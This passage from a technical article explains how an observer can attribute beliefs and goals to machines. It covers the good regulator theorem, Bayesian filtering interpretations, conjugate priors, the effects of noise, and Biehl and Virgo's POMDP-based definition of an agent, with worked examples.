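| Q | {B} | 2 | dark | {A} | P | {A} |
| Q | {B} | 2 | 1 or 2 | empty | P | {A} |

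In every row the exact posterior lies within the next state's belief, so ψ is consistent. The rows with an empty posterior describe subjectively impossible lamp signals, such as a dark lamp when the agent is in U. In the remaining four rows the two sets are equal, so the agent forgets nothing. Its actions also make sense given its beliefs. In U either button is safe. In P the agent presses the button that is safe in A, and in Q it presses the one that is safe in B.

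Swapping the beliefs of P and Q shows how a map can fail. If P believed B, pressing button 1 would lead to F, but the next state, Q, would have the belief {A}, which does not include F. The observer could repair the inconsistency by adding F to Q's belief and making any further changes needed, but the agent would then no longer believe it was meeting its goal.

The largest regulating set gives the same belief for U but vaguer ones for the other two states:

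ψ(P) = {A, B0}, ψ(Q) = {B, A0}.

These beliefs are consistent only because of forgetting. When the lamp shows 1, a perfect reasoner concludes that the environment is in A, but the agent moves to P, where it believes the environment could be in A or B0. No state leads to B0, so allowing for it serves no purpose in a run that starts with the agent in U. The largest set includes B0 because an agent that started in P with the environment in B0 would also succeed.

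One can count every consistent belief map on this model by counting forward-closed sets. The 15 joint states divide into three groups that never lead into one another:

- The six joint states in the largest regulating set form one group. The pairs (P, A) and (Q, B) lead to each other, and each of the other four leads to one of them. A non-empty forward-closed set must contain the two alternating pairs and may contain any selection of the other four, which gives 16 sets, or 17 with the empty one.
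- In the six doomed joint states with the agent in P or Q, (P, F) and (Q, F) lead to each other. Two chains lead into them, (P, A0) → (Q, A) → (P, F) and (Q, B0) → (P, B) → (Q, F). A non-empty set must contain both F pairs. From each chain it can add neither of the earlier pairs, only the later of the two, or both. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 sets, or 10 with the empty one.
- The doomed joint states with the agent in U form a single chain, (U, A) → (U, B) → (U, F), which has four forward-closed subsets, counting the empty one.

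The choices from the three groups are independent, so there are 17 × 10 × 4 = 680 forward-closed sets and 680 consistent belief maps. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign a set of environment states to each of the three agent states, so about one in 48 is consistent. Most of the 680 allow F somewhere. A regulating set must avoid both doomed groups and contain at least one element of the remaining group, which leaves 16 sets.

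All 16 regulating sets contain (P, A) and (Q, B), and none contains (P, B) or (Q, A). So an observer who uses the real environment as the model and attributes the goal of avoiding F must interpret P as allowing for A but not B, and Q as allowing for B but not A. The sets differ only in their pairs involving A0 or B0. The smallest, {(P, A), (Q, B)}, gives U an absurd belief. If (U, A0) is added, the agent starts out certain that the environment is in A0. If the environment is actually in B0, the lamp shows 2, which this belief rules out. The agent still moves to Q and succeeds, but the observer can no longer explain its new belief, {B}, as a conclusion from the old one.

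### Where the theorem applies

The theorem applies to deterministic machines in discrete time. The machines can have infinitely many states, since the proof does not depend on the number of states, although an observer might then have trouble finding a regulating set. The agent need not sense the environment's full state. In the two-button example, it cannot tell A from B by looking at the lamp.

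The environment in the theorem also does not have to be the one that the agent is in. Virgo and colleagues point out that an observer can take any hypothetical environment that the agent would regulate successfully and interpret the agent as having that environment as its model. If someone disconnects both buttons, the two-button agent keeps switching between P and Q, and an observer can still interpret it as believing in A and B. An agent that would succeed in many environments therefore has many possible models, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. Even in the agent's real environment, a simpler model may be more useful to the observer.

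Virgo and colleagues call the extension to environments with several possible next states straightforward, and it requires only small changes. The evolution function returns a set of possible pairs (y′, s) instead of a single pair. A set of joint states is forward-closed if every possible successor of each member is also in the set, and the exact posterior contains every next state that could have come with the sensor value. The proof of the lemma still works with "every possible next state" in place of "the next state".

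Probabilistic beliefs are harder to accommodate. A regulating set contains the environment states that go with each agent state but not their probabilities, so an observer would need another way to choose a probability distribution. Forgetting is also harder to model with probabilities. With sets, a vaguer belief is a larger set that includes the original, so it is still true whenever the original was. Probability distributions have no equally simple counterpart, because making one state more probable makes others less so. The machines used here also have continuous-time versions, but Virgo and colleagues describe their results as somewhat specialised to the discrete, non-random case.

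### Work since August 2025

Virgo and colleagues released the paper in August 2025, and it appeared that October in the proceedings of an international conference on artificial life. Few publications have followed up on it, and most of them apply the theorem or reach a similar conclusion in a different way.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (Zhuravlev, 2026) applies the theorem to a speculative theory of physics in which space and time emerge from a changing network. An observer in this theory is a part of the network that persists by predicting what happens at its boundary. Zhuravlev argues that such observers satisfy the theorem's conditions and must therefore maintain internal models. The argument has serious gaps. Zhuravlev never specifies a good set or a regulating set, and treats regulation as reducing prediction error, which comes in degrees. The definition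 of prediction error also assumes that the observer already has an internal model. And the theorem would at most show that someone could interpret the observers as having beliefs, not that they contain the adjustable predictive model that Zhuravlev's later steps require.

Two other works use different definitions of a model. Ruffini, who scores regulators by how much simpler they make a system's output, treats the regulator and the world as computer programs. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest possible description of the world's program. Let M be the number of bits that the two programs share in this sense, and let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator simplifies the output. Ruffini starts from a prior that favours short programs and proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and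 regulator is at most

C × 2^M × 2^−Δ,

where C is a constant. If the regulator simplifies the output by 20 bits, the upper limit for a pair that shares 5 bits is about 33,000 times lower than for a pair that shares 20. Strong regulation is therefore evidence of shared structure, though it does not guarantee it. No program can calculate the exact quantities in this formula, so in practice one has to estimate them with compression software. Ruffini's result also concerns how much the regulator and the world have in common overall, so it does not assign a belief to each of the regulator's states.

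The theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) apply to agents that act under uncertainty on a family of tasks that involve predicting the effects of actions. If an agent's average regret (how far it falls short of the best possible performance) is low over these tasks, and enough of them have a clearly better answer, then its memory must distinguish between situations that call for different predictions. This is a claim about what is inside the agent, so it is stronger than a claim about how an observer could interpret the agent. The theorems also need a stronger assumption, since the agent must do well across many prediction tasks, whereas a good regulator in the sense of Virgo and colleagues needs only one starting point from which it never fails.

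## Checking probabilistic beliefs against Bayes' rule

A regulating set sorts environment states into possible and impossible, so the beliefs an observer reads off it do not distinguish a likely state from a barely possible one. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo et al., 2021) attributes beliefs that come in degrees, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain. The systems in that paper only receive inputs and have no actions or goals, so there is no regulating set to supply the beliefs. The observer must propose them and check whether they change as Bayes' rule requires.

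Bayes' rule is a method for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. The reasoner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the *prior*) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

### Two routes to the same belief

An interpretation involves three things:

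- The *machine* has a set X of states and a set S of inputs. When it is in state x and receives input s, it moves to state x′ with probability γ(x′ | x, s). If all these probabilities are 0 or 1, the machine is deterministic.
- The *interpretation map* ψ gives each machine state a probability distribution over a set Z of hidden states. The number ψ(z | x) is the probability that the observer attributes to z when the machine is in state x.
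- The *attributed model* κ (the Greek letter kappa) describes how the hidden state changes and produces inputs. The number κ(z′, s | z) is the probability that hidden state z gives way to z′ and sends the machine the input s as it does so.

An experimenter could measure γ. The observer chooses Z, ψ and κ.

Suppose a box on a windowsill registers each evening whether the day was wet or dry, and remembers only the latest reading, so it has two states, "wet" and "dry". An observer might take the hidden state to be the next day's weather, and attribute to the box a model in which each day has an 80 per cent chance of the same weather as the day before. The natural interpretation map then assigns the state "wet" the belief that the next day has an 80 per cent chance of being wet, and the state "dry" the belief that this chance is 20 per cent.

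To check an interpretation against Bayes' rule, the observer takes a state and an input and finds the new belief in two ways. The first is to let the machine update and look up the belief of its new state. The second is to look up the belief of the old state and apply Bayes' rule to it, using the model and the input. The interpretation is consistent if both methods give the same distribution for every state and input.

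Suppose the box is in the state "wet" and the day turns out dry. In the first route, the box moves to "dry", to which the observer assigns a 20 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. In the second, the observer starts with an 80 per cent chance that today is wet, learns that it is dry, and uses the model to calculate a 20 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. The routes agree, as they do for the other three combinations of state and input. They would disagree if the observer kept the same model but assigned "dry" a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow.

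Virgo and colleagues call this a *Bayesian filtering interpretation*. In engineering, "filtering" means tracking a hidden state that changes while the evidence comes in. If the hidden state never changes, like the bias of a coin, they call it a *Bayesian inference interpretation*.

### The consistency equation

When the machine is in state x, its attributed belief and model together give a probability to each combination of next hidden state and next input:

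P_x(z′, s) = Σ_z ψ(z | x) κ(z′, s | z).

Adding these up over z′ gives P_x(s), the attributed probability that the next input is s. For finite sets, the consistency equation is

P_x(z′, s) γ(x′ | x, s) = P_x(s) γ(x′ | x, s) ψ(z′ | x′)

for all x, x′, s and z′. If the machine cannot move from x to x′ on input s, then γ(x′ | x, s) is zero and the equation holds automatically. If it can, γ cancels, which leaves

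P_x(z′, s) = P_x(s) ψ(z′ | x′).

When P_x(s) is positive, dividing by it gives ψ(z′ | x′) = P_x(z′, s) / P_x(s), which is Bayes' rule. For the box in the state "wet", the attributed probability of a dry day followed by a wet one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability of a dry day is 0.2. Bayes' rule therefore requires a new belief of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, which matches the box's actual new belief. When P_x(s) is zero, the input is subjectively impossible and both sides of the equation before division are zero, so any new belief satisfies it.

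The equation covers only one step at a time, but Virgo and colleagues prove that it has a consequence for whole sequences of inputs when the machine is deterministic. After any sequence that the initial belief and model allow, the belief of the machine's final state is the same as the one a reasoner would reach by conditioning on a complete record of the inputs at once. The box's single remembered reading is therefore as useful for prediction as a full record of the weather would be, because in the attributed model only the latest day helps to predict the next. Virgo and colleagues expect the same result for machines that update at random, but they have not proved it.

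### Conjugate priors in reverse

The equation comes from a shortcut in statistics. Suppose a statistician wants to learn the bias of a coin and starts out regarding every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each flip changes the whole curve of probabilities over the possible biases, but the statistician only has to update two numbers, because every curve is a Beta distribution and two numbers specify which one. The flat starting curve is Beta(1, 1). Heads adds one to the first number and tails adds one to the second, so after one head and three tails the curve is Beta(2, 4).

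Statisticians call a family of priors *conjugate* to a model when every posterior stays in the family, so that they only need to update the parameters. Jacobs (2017), in *A Channel-Based Perspective on Conjugate Priors*, found that textbooks define this idea informally, and gave an exact definition. It uses an equation to relate a family of priors, a model of how observations arise, and a function that computes the new parameters from the old ones and an observation.

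Virgo and colleagues treat that function as a machine, with the numbers as its states and the observations as its inputs. For a deterministic machine and a hidden state that never changes, their consistency equation is exactly the one that Jacobs gave. As Baltieri and colleagues note, a statistician starts with a model and looks for a convenient family of priors with an update function to go with it, whereas the observer starts with the machine's update function and asks which priors and models fit. Every entry in a statistician's table of conjugate priors is therefore also an example of a machine with a consistent interpretation.

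### A counter that infers the bias of a coin

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that stores one number, d, instead of the two needed for a Beta distribution. This number is the count of heads so far minus the count of tails. An observer can interpret the machine as deciding whether the coin lands heads with probability p or 1 − p, where p is greater than one half.

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by p/(1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same amount. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, and the odds depend only on d:

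odds = (p/(1 − p))^d, so ψ(heads-biased | d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

(The formula in the paper contains a slip: its two probabilities add up to one half, and they move in the wrong direction.)

| d | Belief in the heads-biased coin, p = 2/3 | Belief in the heads-biased coin, p = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.964 |

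When p = 2/3 and d = 2, the belief is 0.8. If the next flip is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies 0.8 by 2/3 and the remaining 0.2 by 1/3, giving 0.533 and 0.067. Dividing 0.533 by their sum, 0.6, gives an updated belief of 0.889. The flip also moves the counter to d = 3, where the belief in the table is also 0.889.

The column for p = 3/4 passes the same test, as does every other value of p. The observer may also start from unequal odds. Prior odds of 3 to 1, for example, make all the odds three times as large. Nothing inside the counter favours one of these interpretations, so d = 2 could mean a belief of 0.8, 0.9, or almost any other value.

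Bayes' rule does exclude some interpretations of the counter, however. Suppose an observer interprets it as having beliefs about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 90 per cent of the time. A head followed by a tail returns the counter to its earlier state. But the head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.9/0.5 and the tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, leaving them at 36 per cent of their earlier value. No table assigning a belief to each state can record that change, since the state is the same before and after. The interpretation is consistent only if the observer attributes to the counter complete certainty about which coin it is, because no evidence could then change the belief.

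A machine that counts heads and tails separately allows more interpretations. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias with Beta distributions over every possible value, or can subtract one count from the other and use the table above to interpret it as choosing between two biases.

### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

Beliefs can pass the consistency test and still be false, as they can for the car park counter, because the equation has no term for the real environment.

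Probabilistic beliefs can also be confidently false, even when every update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the coin is fair, and the observer uses the interpretation with p = 2/3. Both hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and that it does so with probability 1/3, are then false. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1. The observer would then have to describe the counter as more than 99 per cent sure of one of the false hypotheses.

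The attributed model can also be wrong about how the inputs depend on one another. If the flips alternate, starting with heads, the counter keeps switching between 0 and 1. At d = 1, the attributed probability of heads on the next flip is 5/9, but the next flip is always tails. Because the model treats flips as independent given the bias, no sequence of inputs can lead to a belief that they alternate.

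### One definition for probabilities and possibilities

Virgo and colleagues write their equation in *string diagrams*, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. Joining two boxes end to end means running one process after the other, and putting them side by side means running them independently. A wire can also split in two, which copies a value, or end, which discards it. The consistency equation is then an equality between two diagrams and contains no numbers.

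A *Markov category* is a collection of processes that obey certain rules for joining, copying and discarding. One rule is that running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. A process counts as deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the process on each copy. Rolling a die is not deterministic in this sense, because copying the result of one roll always gives two equal numbers, while rolling twice usually gives different ones.

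*Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Klingler and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruder arithmetic that obeys these rules, as ordinary probability does. This arithmetic replaces each probability with 1 if the outcome is possible and 0 if it is not, and sets 1 + 1 = 1. The sum that defines P_x(z′, s) then equals 1 exactly when at least one hidden state that the machine "believes" possible could lead to z′ and s, which is the rule for updating a set of possibilities. One definition therefore covers both kinds of belief, and a proof that uses only the diagrams holds for both. Two programmers, one of them a co-author of the paper, wrote a Bayesian filter in C++ that runs on either probabilities or bare possibilities with no change to its code.

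An observer who has a consistent probabilistic interpretation can turn it into a possibilistic one by keeping only the hidden states with positive probability. The result is still consistent, but it may be much less informative. For the coin counter, both coins have positive probability at every value of d, so the possibilistic version attributes the same belief to every state of the counter.

A direct translation of the 2021 equation is also stricter than the condition in the 2025 theorem. It requires the new set of possibilities to equal the exact posterior, and it allows neither forgetting nor empty beliefs. The thermostat's beliefs would fail this test because they rely on forgetting. In the 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues accordingly describe their notion of model as closely related to Bayesian filtering interpretations, rather than as a special case of them.

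*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) uses Markov categories to explain where the consistency equation comes from. Given a model of a hidden process, it constructs an ideal reasoner whose states are all the probability distributions over the hidden states, and which updates them by Bayes' rule. An ordinary machine has a consistent interpretation when an interpretation map takes its states to states of the ideal reasoner so that predictions and updates match. Conant and Ashby's theorem also concerned a structure-preserving map, but theirs ran from the regulated system to the regulator.

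The main theorem of the 2023 paper is that these translations correspond one to one with the ways of reading the machine's states as distributions that satisfy the consistency equation. In category theory, the construction of the ideal reasoner is one half of an *adjunction*, a precise pairing between two constructions that run in opposite directions. The equation differs slightly from the 2021 version because Virgo now considers only *unifilar* machines, in which the output may be random but the next state is fixed once the input and output are known, except after outputs that have probability zero.

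Conjugate priors and the Kalman filter are both special cases of this theorem. The Kalman filter, which control engineers commonly use to track a moving quantity through noisy measurements, has a state consisting of an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The translation maps this state to the normal distribution with that mean and spread.

### What noise does to an interpretation

The consistency equation severely limits noisy machines. Virgo and colleagues cancelled γ(x′ | x, s) from both sides, after which it mattered only whether that probability was zero. In the finite case, the interpretations that a machine allows therefore depend on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

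Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has three states, 0, 1 and 2. In the model attributed to the machine, a hidden variable has the fixed value 1 or 2, and every input reveals which. State 0 represents a belief that the two values are equally likely, state 1 represents certainty that the value is 1, and state 2 represents certainty that it is 2. Input 1 takes the machine from state 0 to state 1 and then keeps it there, and input 2 does the same for state 2. If the machine is in state 1 and receives input 2, which its belief rules out, it jumps to a random state. They do not give the probabilities of these jumps, because the interpretation is the same for any positive values.

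Random jumps cause no problem there because they happen only after subjectively impossible inputs. After any other input, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior, so the machine can move randomly only among states that have that posterior as their belief.

It follows that a machine with enough noise can have no informative interpretation at all. Suppose that every input can take the machine from any state to any other, so that γ(x′ | x, s) is always positive. Pick any state x. The probabilities P_x(s) add up to one, so at least one input s has a positive probability. For that input,

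ψ(z′ | x′) = P_x(z′, s) / P_x(s)

for every x′, since the machine could move to any of them. But x′ does not appear on the right-hand side. All the states therefore have the same belief, and the interpretation is trivial. The argument uses only one starting state, so even a single state from which every input can lead anywhere is enough to make every consistent interpretation of the machine trivial.

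Much milder noise can have the same effect. Suppose the coin counter misses one head in a million. After a head, a counter at d might move to d + 1 or stay at d, so those two states must have the same belief. This holds for every d, so all the states must share one belief, unless the observer attributes a belief that rules out heads. A device that almost everyone would describe as tracking the coin's bias therefore has no informative interpretation of that kind.

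The theory depends on whether a transition is strictly impossible or just very rare, which is awkward for a theory of physical systems. Heat makes the parts of any real device jostle at random, so a physicist might reasonably give every transition some tiny probability. This dependence also makes interpretations hard to test. An experimenter who has never seen a certain transition in a million trials can conclude that it is rare, but no finite number of trials can establish that it is impossible.

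An observer can sometimes preserve the interpretation by treating a fault in the machine as an input from the environment. If the counter misses heads and tails equally often, the observer can say that it occasionally receives an input called "nothing". This input is equally likely with either coin, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, which matches the unchanged count. Treating other faults as inputs can imply strange beliefs. Suppose a cosmic ray sometimes adds five to the count. If the observer treats the ray as an input and keeps p = 2/3, the odds must rise by a factor of 2⁵. Under the attributed model, such rays must therefore be 32 times as likely when the coin favours heads.

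Even a machine without noise can fail the check if its reasoning is only approximately Bayesian. Suppose the counter has limited memory and cannot go above 10. At d = 10 with p = 2/3, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the belief is 0.9990. Another head should raise the belief to 0.9995, but the counter stays at 10. This error is tiny and would rarely matter, but the equation fails just as it would if the counter had ignored the evidence.

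Many practical methods of inference are approximate, including the versions of the Kalman filter that engineers use for nonlinear systems. Fritz and colleagues think some of these filters will need an extended framework that represents approximation explicitly. Virgo and colleagues expect approximate inference to have its own consistency equations, perhaps similar to the free energy principle, but leave finding them to later work. Allowing a small error at each step would not solve the problem, because small errors can accumulate over many steps, and a large enough allowance would permit almost any interpretation.

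## Adding rewards and optimal action

A machine that only observes doesn't use its beliefs to choose actions. The regulators in the 2025 theorem do act, but their goal is only to stay within a good set, so a room at 18 °C counts as no better than one at 0 °C if both are outside the set. In 2022, Biehl and Virgo combined Bayesian beliefs with actions and with goals that can be met to different degrees. They asked when an observer can interpret a machine as taking the best action given its beliefs.

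### Decisions with a hidden state

Biehl and Virgo base their notion of a goal on the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard way to describe decisions made without full information. Hauskrecht gives the example of a doctor who cannot observe a patient's disease directly (*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 2000). The doctor can wait, order a test or operate. Waiting may let the disease progress, tests cost something and are not fully reliable, and the wrong treatment can make the patient worse.

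A POMDP has a set Z of hidden states, a set A of actions and a set S of sensor values, together with:

- a model κ, where κ(z′, s | z, a) is the probability that action a in hidden state z leads to hidden state z′ and sensor value s
- a reward R(z, a), which is a number for each hidden state and action
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The aim is to maximise the expected value of R₁ + βR₂ + β²R₃ + …, where Rₙ is the reward at step n. If β is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

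The doctor has to choose based on past treatments and test results, a record that grows with every visit. In the standard model, a probability distribution over the current hidden state, called a *belief state*, preserves everything in the record that matters for choosing well. Hauskrecht mentions an exception for cases where observations arrive late or actions take effect late.

After action a and sensor value s, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief f(b, a, s):

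f(b, a, s)(z′) = Σ_z κ(z′, s | z, a) b(z) / P(s | b, a).

Here P(s | b, a) is the total probability of the sensor value s, which is the numerator summed over every z′.

Now let V(b) be the most discounted reward that anyone could expect to collect starting from belief b. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(b) = max_a [ Σ_z b(z) R(z, a) + β Σ_s P(s | b, a) V(f(b, a, s)) ].

The first sum is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the expected value of the next belief. A test may cost money now without curing anyone, but it can still be the best action because it leads to a sharper belief and therefore to better treatment. The optimal policy π* gives, for each belief, an action that achieves the maximum. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) writes the equation with a minimum because it uses costs instead of rewards.

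### When a machine counts as solving a POMDP

Biehl and Virgo consider *stochastic Moore machines*, whose next state may be random. As before, r(x) is the output in state x. An observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if there is an interpretation map ψ that meets two conditions:

1. The beliefs pass the Bayesian consistency check, with a model that now includes the effect of the machine's action.
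2. In every state x, the output is the optimal action for the attributed belief: r(x) = π*(ψ(x)).

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the pair of a machine and a POMDP an *agent*. By this definition, a machine is not an agent by itself, and one machine can belong to several agents.

An engineer who has solved a POMDP can build a machine that satisfies the definition by construction, using the belief states as the machine's states. The machine outputs π*(b) in state b and moves to f(b, π*(b), s) when it receives s. The definition also covers machines whose states only represent beliefs, such as a machine that stores the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Two machine states may represent the same belief, so the interpretation can ignore physical details that don't affect the beliefs.

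The second condition compares each action with a belief at a single moment. By itself it would not show that the machine does well over time, since π* is optimal only for a decision-maker whose beliefs follow the update rule f. Proposition 1 in Biehl and Virgo's paper closes this gap. Suppose the machine is in state x and receives an input s that has positive probability under the interpretation. Then for every state x′ to which it might move,

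ψ(x′) = f(ψ(x), π*(ψ(x)), s).

The proof starts from the consistency equation, which reduces to Bayes' rule for any move that can happen, as it did for machines that only observe, but now with the action r(x) included. The second condition lets us replace r(x) with π*(ψ(x)), which gives the equation above. The attributed beliefs therefore change as the Bellman equation assumes. According to the attributed model, no other way of acting would earn more on average from the belief ψ(x) onwards.

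After a subjectively impossible input, the machine may again do anything. Biehl and Virgo think this is reasonable, because an interpretation that rules out an event should have no implications for what happens after it.

### Rewards that the machine never receives

In Biehl and Virgo's definition, the observer uses a reward to describe what the machine's actions are good for. A biologist might similarly describe a moth's behaviour using a scale of better and worse outcomes, even though the moth contains no such scale. The machine never observes the reward, which need not exist physically. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program receives a reward signal and adjusts its behaviour to get more.

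Examining the machine therefore cannot completely determine the rewards. If the observer doubles every reward, or adds five to each, the optimal actions stay the same and the interpretation still passes.

The POMDP, like any attributed model, need not match the machine's real surroundings. A machine that solves a navigation problem would still count as solving it if someone connected its sensor to a tossed coin, although its actions might then work poorly in its actual environment. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the original work on the free energy principle, which derives the model from the actual environment, so the model cannot be mistaken.

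The consistency check applies even to a machine with no outputs, and an observer can interpret such a machine as taking actions that influence a hidden state, although it cannot affect that state.

### Sondik's example

To show that such interpretations exist, Biehl and Virgo built a machine from a problem that Sondik had already solved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). In *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hansen explains what the problem's numbers represent. A manufacturer cannot see whether consumers prefer its brand (state 1) or not (state 2). It can market a luxury version of its product (action 1) or a standard version (action 2), and then sees whether consumers buy (sensor value 1) or not (sensor value 2).

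Biehl and Virgo give these figures:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next state is 1, from state 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the next state is 1, from state 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of sensor value 1 if the next state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of sensor value 1 if the next state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Reward" in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "Reward" in state 2 | −4 | −3 |

The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

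Suppose m = 0.5, so the machine outputs action 2. The probability that the next hidden state is 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for state 2. The sensor then supplies evidence:

| | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Total | New belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor value 1 | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | 0.625 | 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648 |
| Sensor value 2 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.045 / 0.375 = 0.12 |

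For any m in the range where the machine outputs action 2, the same calculation gives a new belief of (0.36 + 0.09m)/(0.6 + 0.05m) after sensor value 1. This is equivalent to the machine's update rule, and the rules for the other cases also match, so the machine meets the first condition.

The second condition fails if the numbers in the last two rows are rewards to be maximised. At m = 1, the attributed belief is that the hidden state is certainly 1. Action 1 then earns 4 and action 2 earns 0, yet the machine outputs action 2, and no later gain could make up for the difference. The policy makes sense only if the numbers are losses to be minimised. Action 2 then has the smaller loss in state 1 (0 against 4), and action 1 has the smaller loss in state 2 (−4 against −3).

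Sondik's paper supports this reading, since its subtitle is "Discounted Costs" and its abstract describes a discounted cost problem. Later accounts by Bowyer and Hansen differ. Bowyer describes Sondik as maximising reward, and Hansen labels the same numbers "expected reward", which suits the marketing story. But Hansen's calculated results fit only costs. They give action 1 a long-run value of about 18.9 in state 2. If −4 were a reward, the value of continuing would have to be about 25, and no value in the solution is that high. An observer can keep Biehl and Virgo's definition unchanged by reversing the sign of all four numbers.

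A second discrepancy is that Biehl and Virgo have 0.2 for action 1 in the first and third rows, where Hansen has 0.8. This changes the point at which the machine should switch actions. With Hansen's discount factor of 0.9 and the numbers taken as costs, the Bellman equation gives a switching point of about 0.119 for Hansen's figures and about 0.164 for Biehl and Virgo's. In the calculation above, the machine is at m = 0.12 after sensor value 2 and outputs action 2, but the best action there is action 1 on the figures in Biehl and Virgo's table. As printed, the machine therefore updates its beliefs correctly but does not always act optimally on them. Using 0.8 in both places, and changing the machine's updates after action 1 to match, repairs the example. The updates from m = 0.5 stay the same because they involve only action 2.

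A machine built directly from any solved POMDP will still satisfy the definition, so the slip is not a problem with the definition itself, but it does show how much work it can take to check the second condition. Even for this problem, with two hidden states and two actions, an observer has to solve the Bellman equation over a continuous range of beliefs. Bowyer notes that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete even over a limited number of steps, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

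### Optimal machines that fail

The 2025 theorem guarantees an interpretation for every good regulator. Biehl and Virgo's definition only provides a test for whether a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, and some machines that act perfectly in the POMDP fail this test.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step and shows the machine the result. The hidden state is the face showing. The machine can take a pound or leave it, and taking it earns a reward of 1 whichever way the coin landed. A machine with a single state that always takes the pound is therefore optimal.

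Now suppose an observer tries to interpret the machine as solving this POMDP. The machine's only state must have some belief b about the coin. Bayes' rule requires the new belief to be certainty of heads after the machine sees heads, and certainty of tails after it sees tails. But the machine's state never changes, so b would have to be both of these beliefs at once, which means no interpretation map meets the requirements.

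The same argument applies whenever one action is always best and the sensor values are informative enough to change any belief the observer might attribute to the machine. The second condition rules out cases such as a coin that landed before the machine started and never moved again. The observer could then attribute to the machine complete certainty that the coin shows heads, and no evidence would change that belief because it gives tails zero probability.

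The observer can still interpret the one-state machine as solving a simpler POMDP with a single hidden state. In this POMDP, heads and tails are sensor noise, each with probability one half, and taking the pound earns 1 as before. Only one belief about a single hidden state is possible, so it never needs to change. The machine's action is optimal in this POMDP, but the beliefs attributed to the machine are no longer about the coin.

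With the possibilistic beliefs of the 2025 theorem, the observer could keep the coin in the machine's model. The machine's belief could be the set {heads, tails}. When the machine sees heads, the exact posterior is {heads}, but Virgo and colleagues allow a forgetting step that can return the belief to the larger set. Biehl and Virgo's consistency check has no such step, so the machine must keep track of everything its model makes relevant to the hidden state, including things that could never affect its choice.

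One might suspect that this only matters for machines with nothing to decide. Sondik's problem shows otherwise. Hansen describes a method for finding optimal controllers with a small number of states, and for this problem it produces one with three. They are labelled here by the beliefs for which each is the best state to start in:

| Controller state | Suitable beliefs in state 1 | Action | Next, after sensor value 1 | Next, after sensor value 2 |
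|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below about 0.12 | 1 | High | Middle |
| Middle | about 0.12 to 0.47 | 2 | High | Low |
| High | above about 0.47 | 2 | High | Middle |

If it starts in the right state, this controller does as well as any machine that calculates the beliefs exactly. But no observer can give each of its states a single belief that updates correctly. Middle and High both output action 2, and both lead to High after sensor value 1. Under action 2, different beliefs always lead to different posteriors after sensor value 1, so Middle and High would need the same belief. High stays in High after sensor value 1 and moves to Middle after sensor value 2, so that shared belief would have to be the correct posterior in both cases. This is impossible, because sensor value 1 always raises the belief to at least 0.6, while sensor value 2 lowers it to 0.143 or less.

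The controller tracks a range of beliefs. Whenever a belief lies in the range for the controller's current state, the updated belief lies in the range for its next state. Bowyer's account of Sondik's paper describes a class of policies, which Sondik called *finitely transient*, that allow a division of this kind. An observer could attribute to each state its entire range and then check that each exact posterior falls inside the next range, much as the 2025 condition requires each exact posterior to fall inside the next set. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not permit this, because it assigns exactly one probability distribution to each state.

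The test becomes very easy to pass, however, if the observer may choose any POMDP. For any machine without randomness and with a finite number of possible inputs, the observer can choose a POMDP whose hidden state is an exact copy of the machine's own state. Inputs arrive at random, and the copy responds to each one just as the machine does. The reward is 1 for the action that the machine would take in the copied state, and 0 for any other action. The observer can then interpret the machine as always being certain of the copy's state. Each input reveals how the copy has changed, so the machine's beliefs update correctly, and its output always earns the reward.

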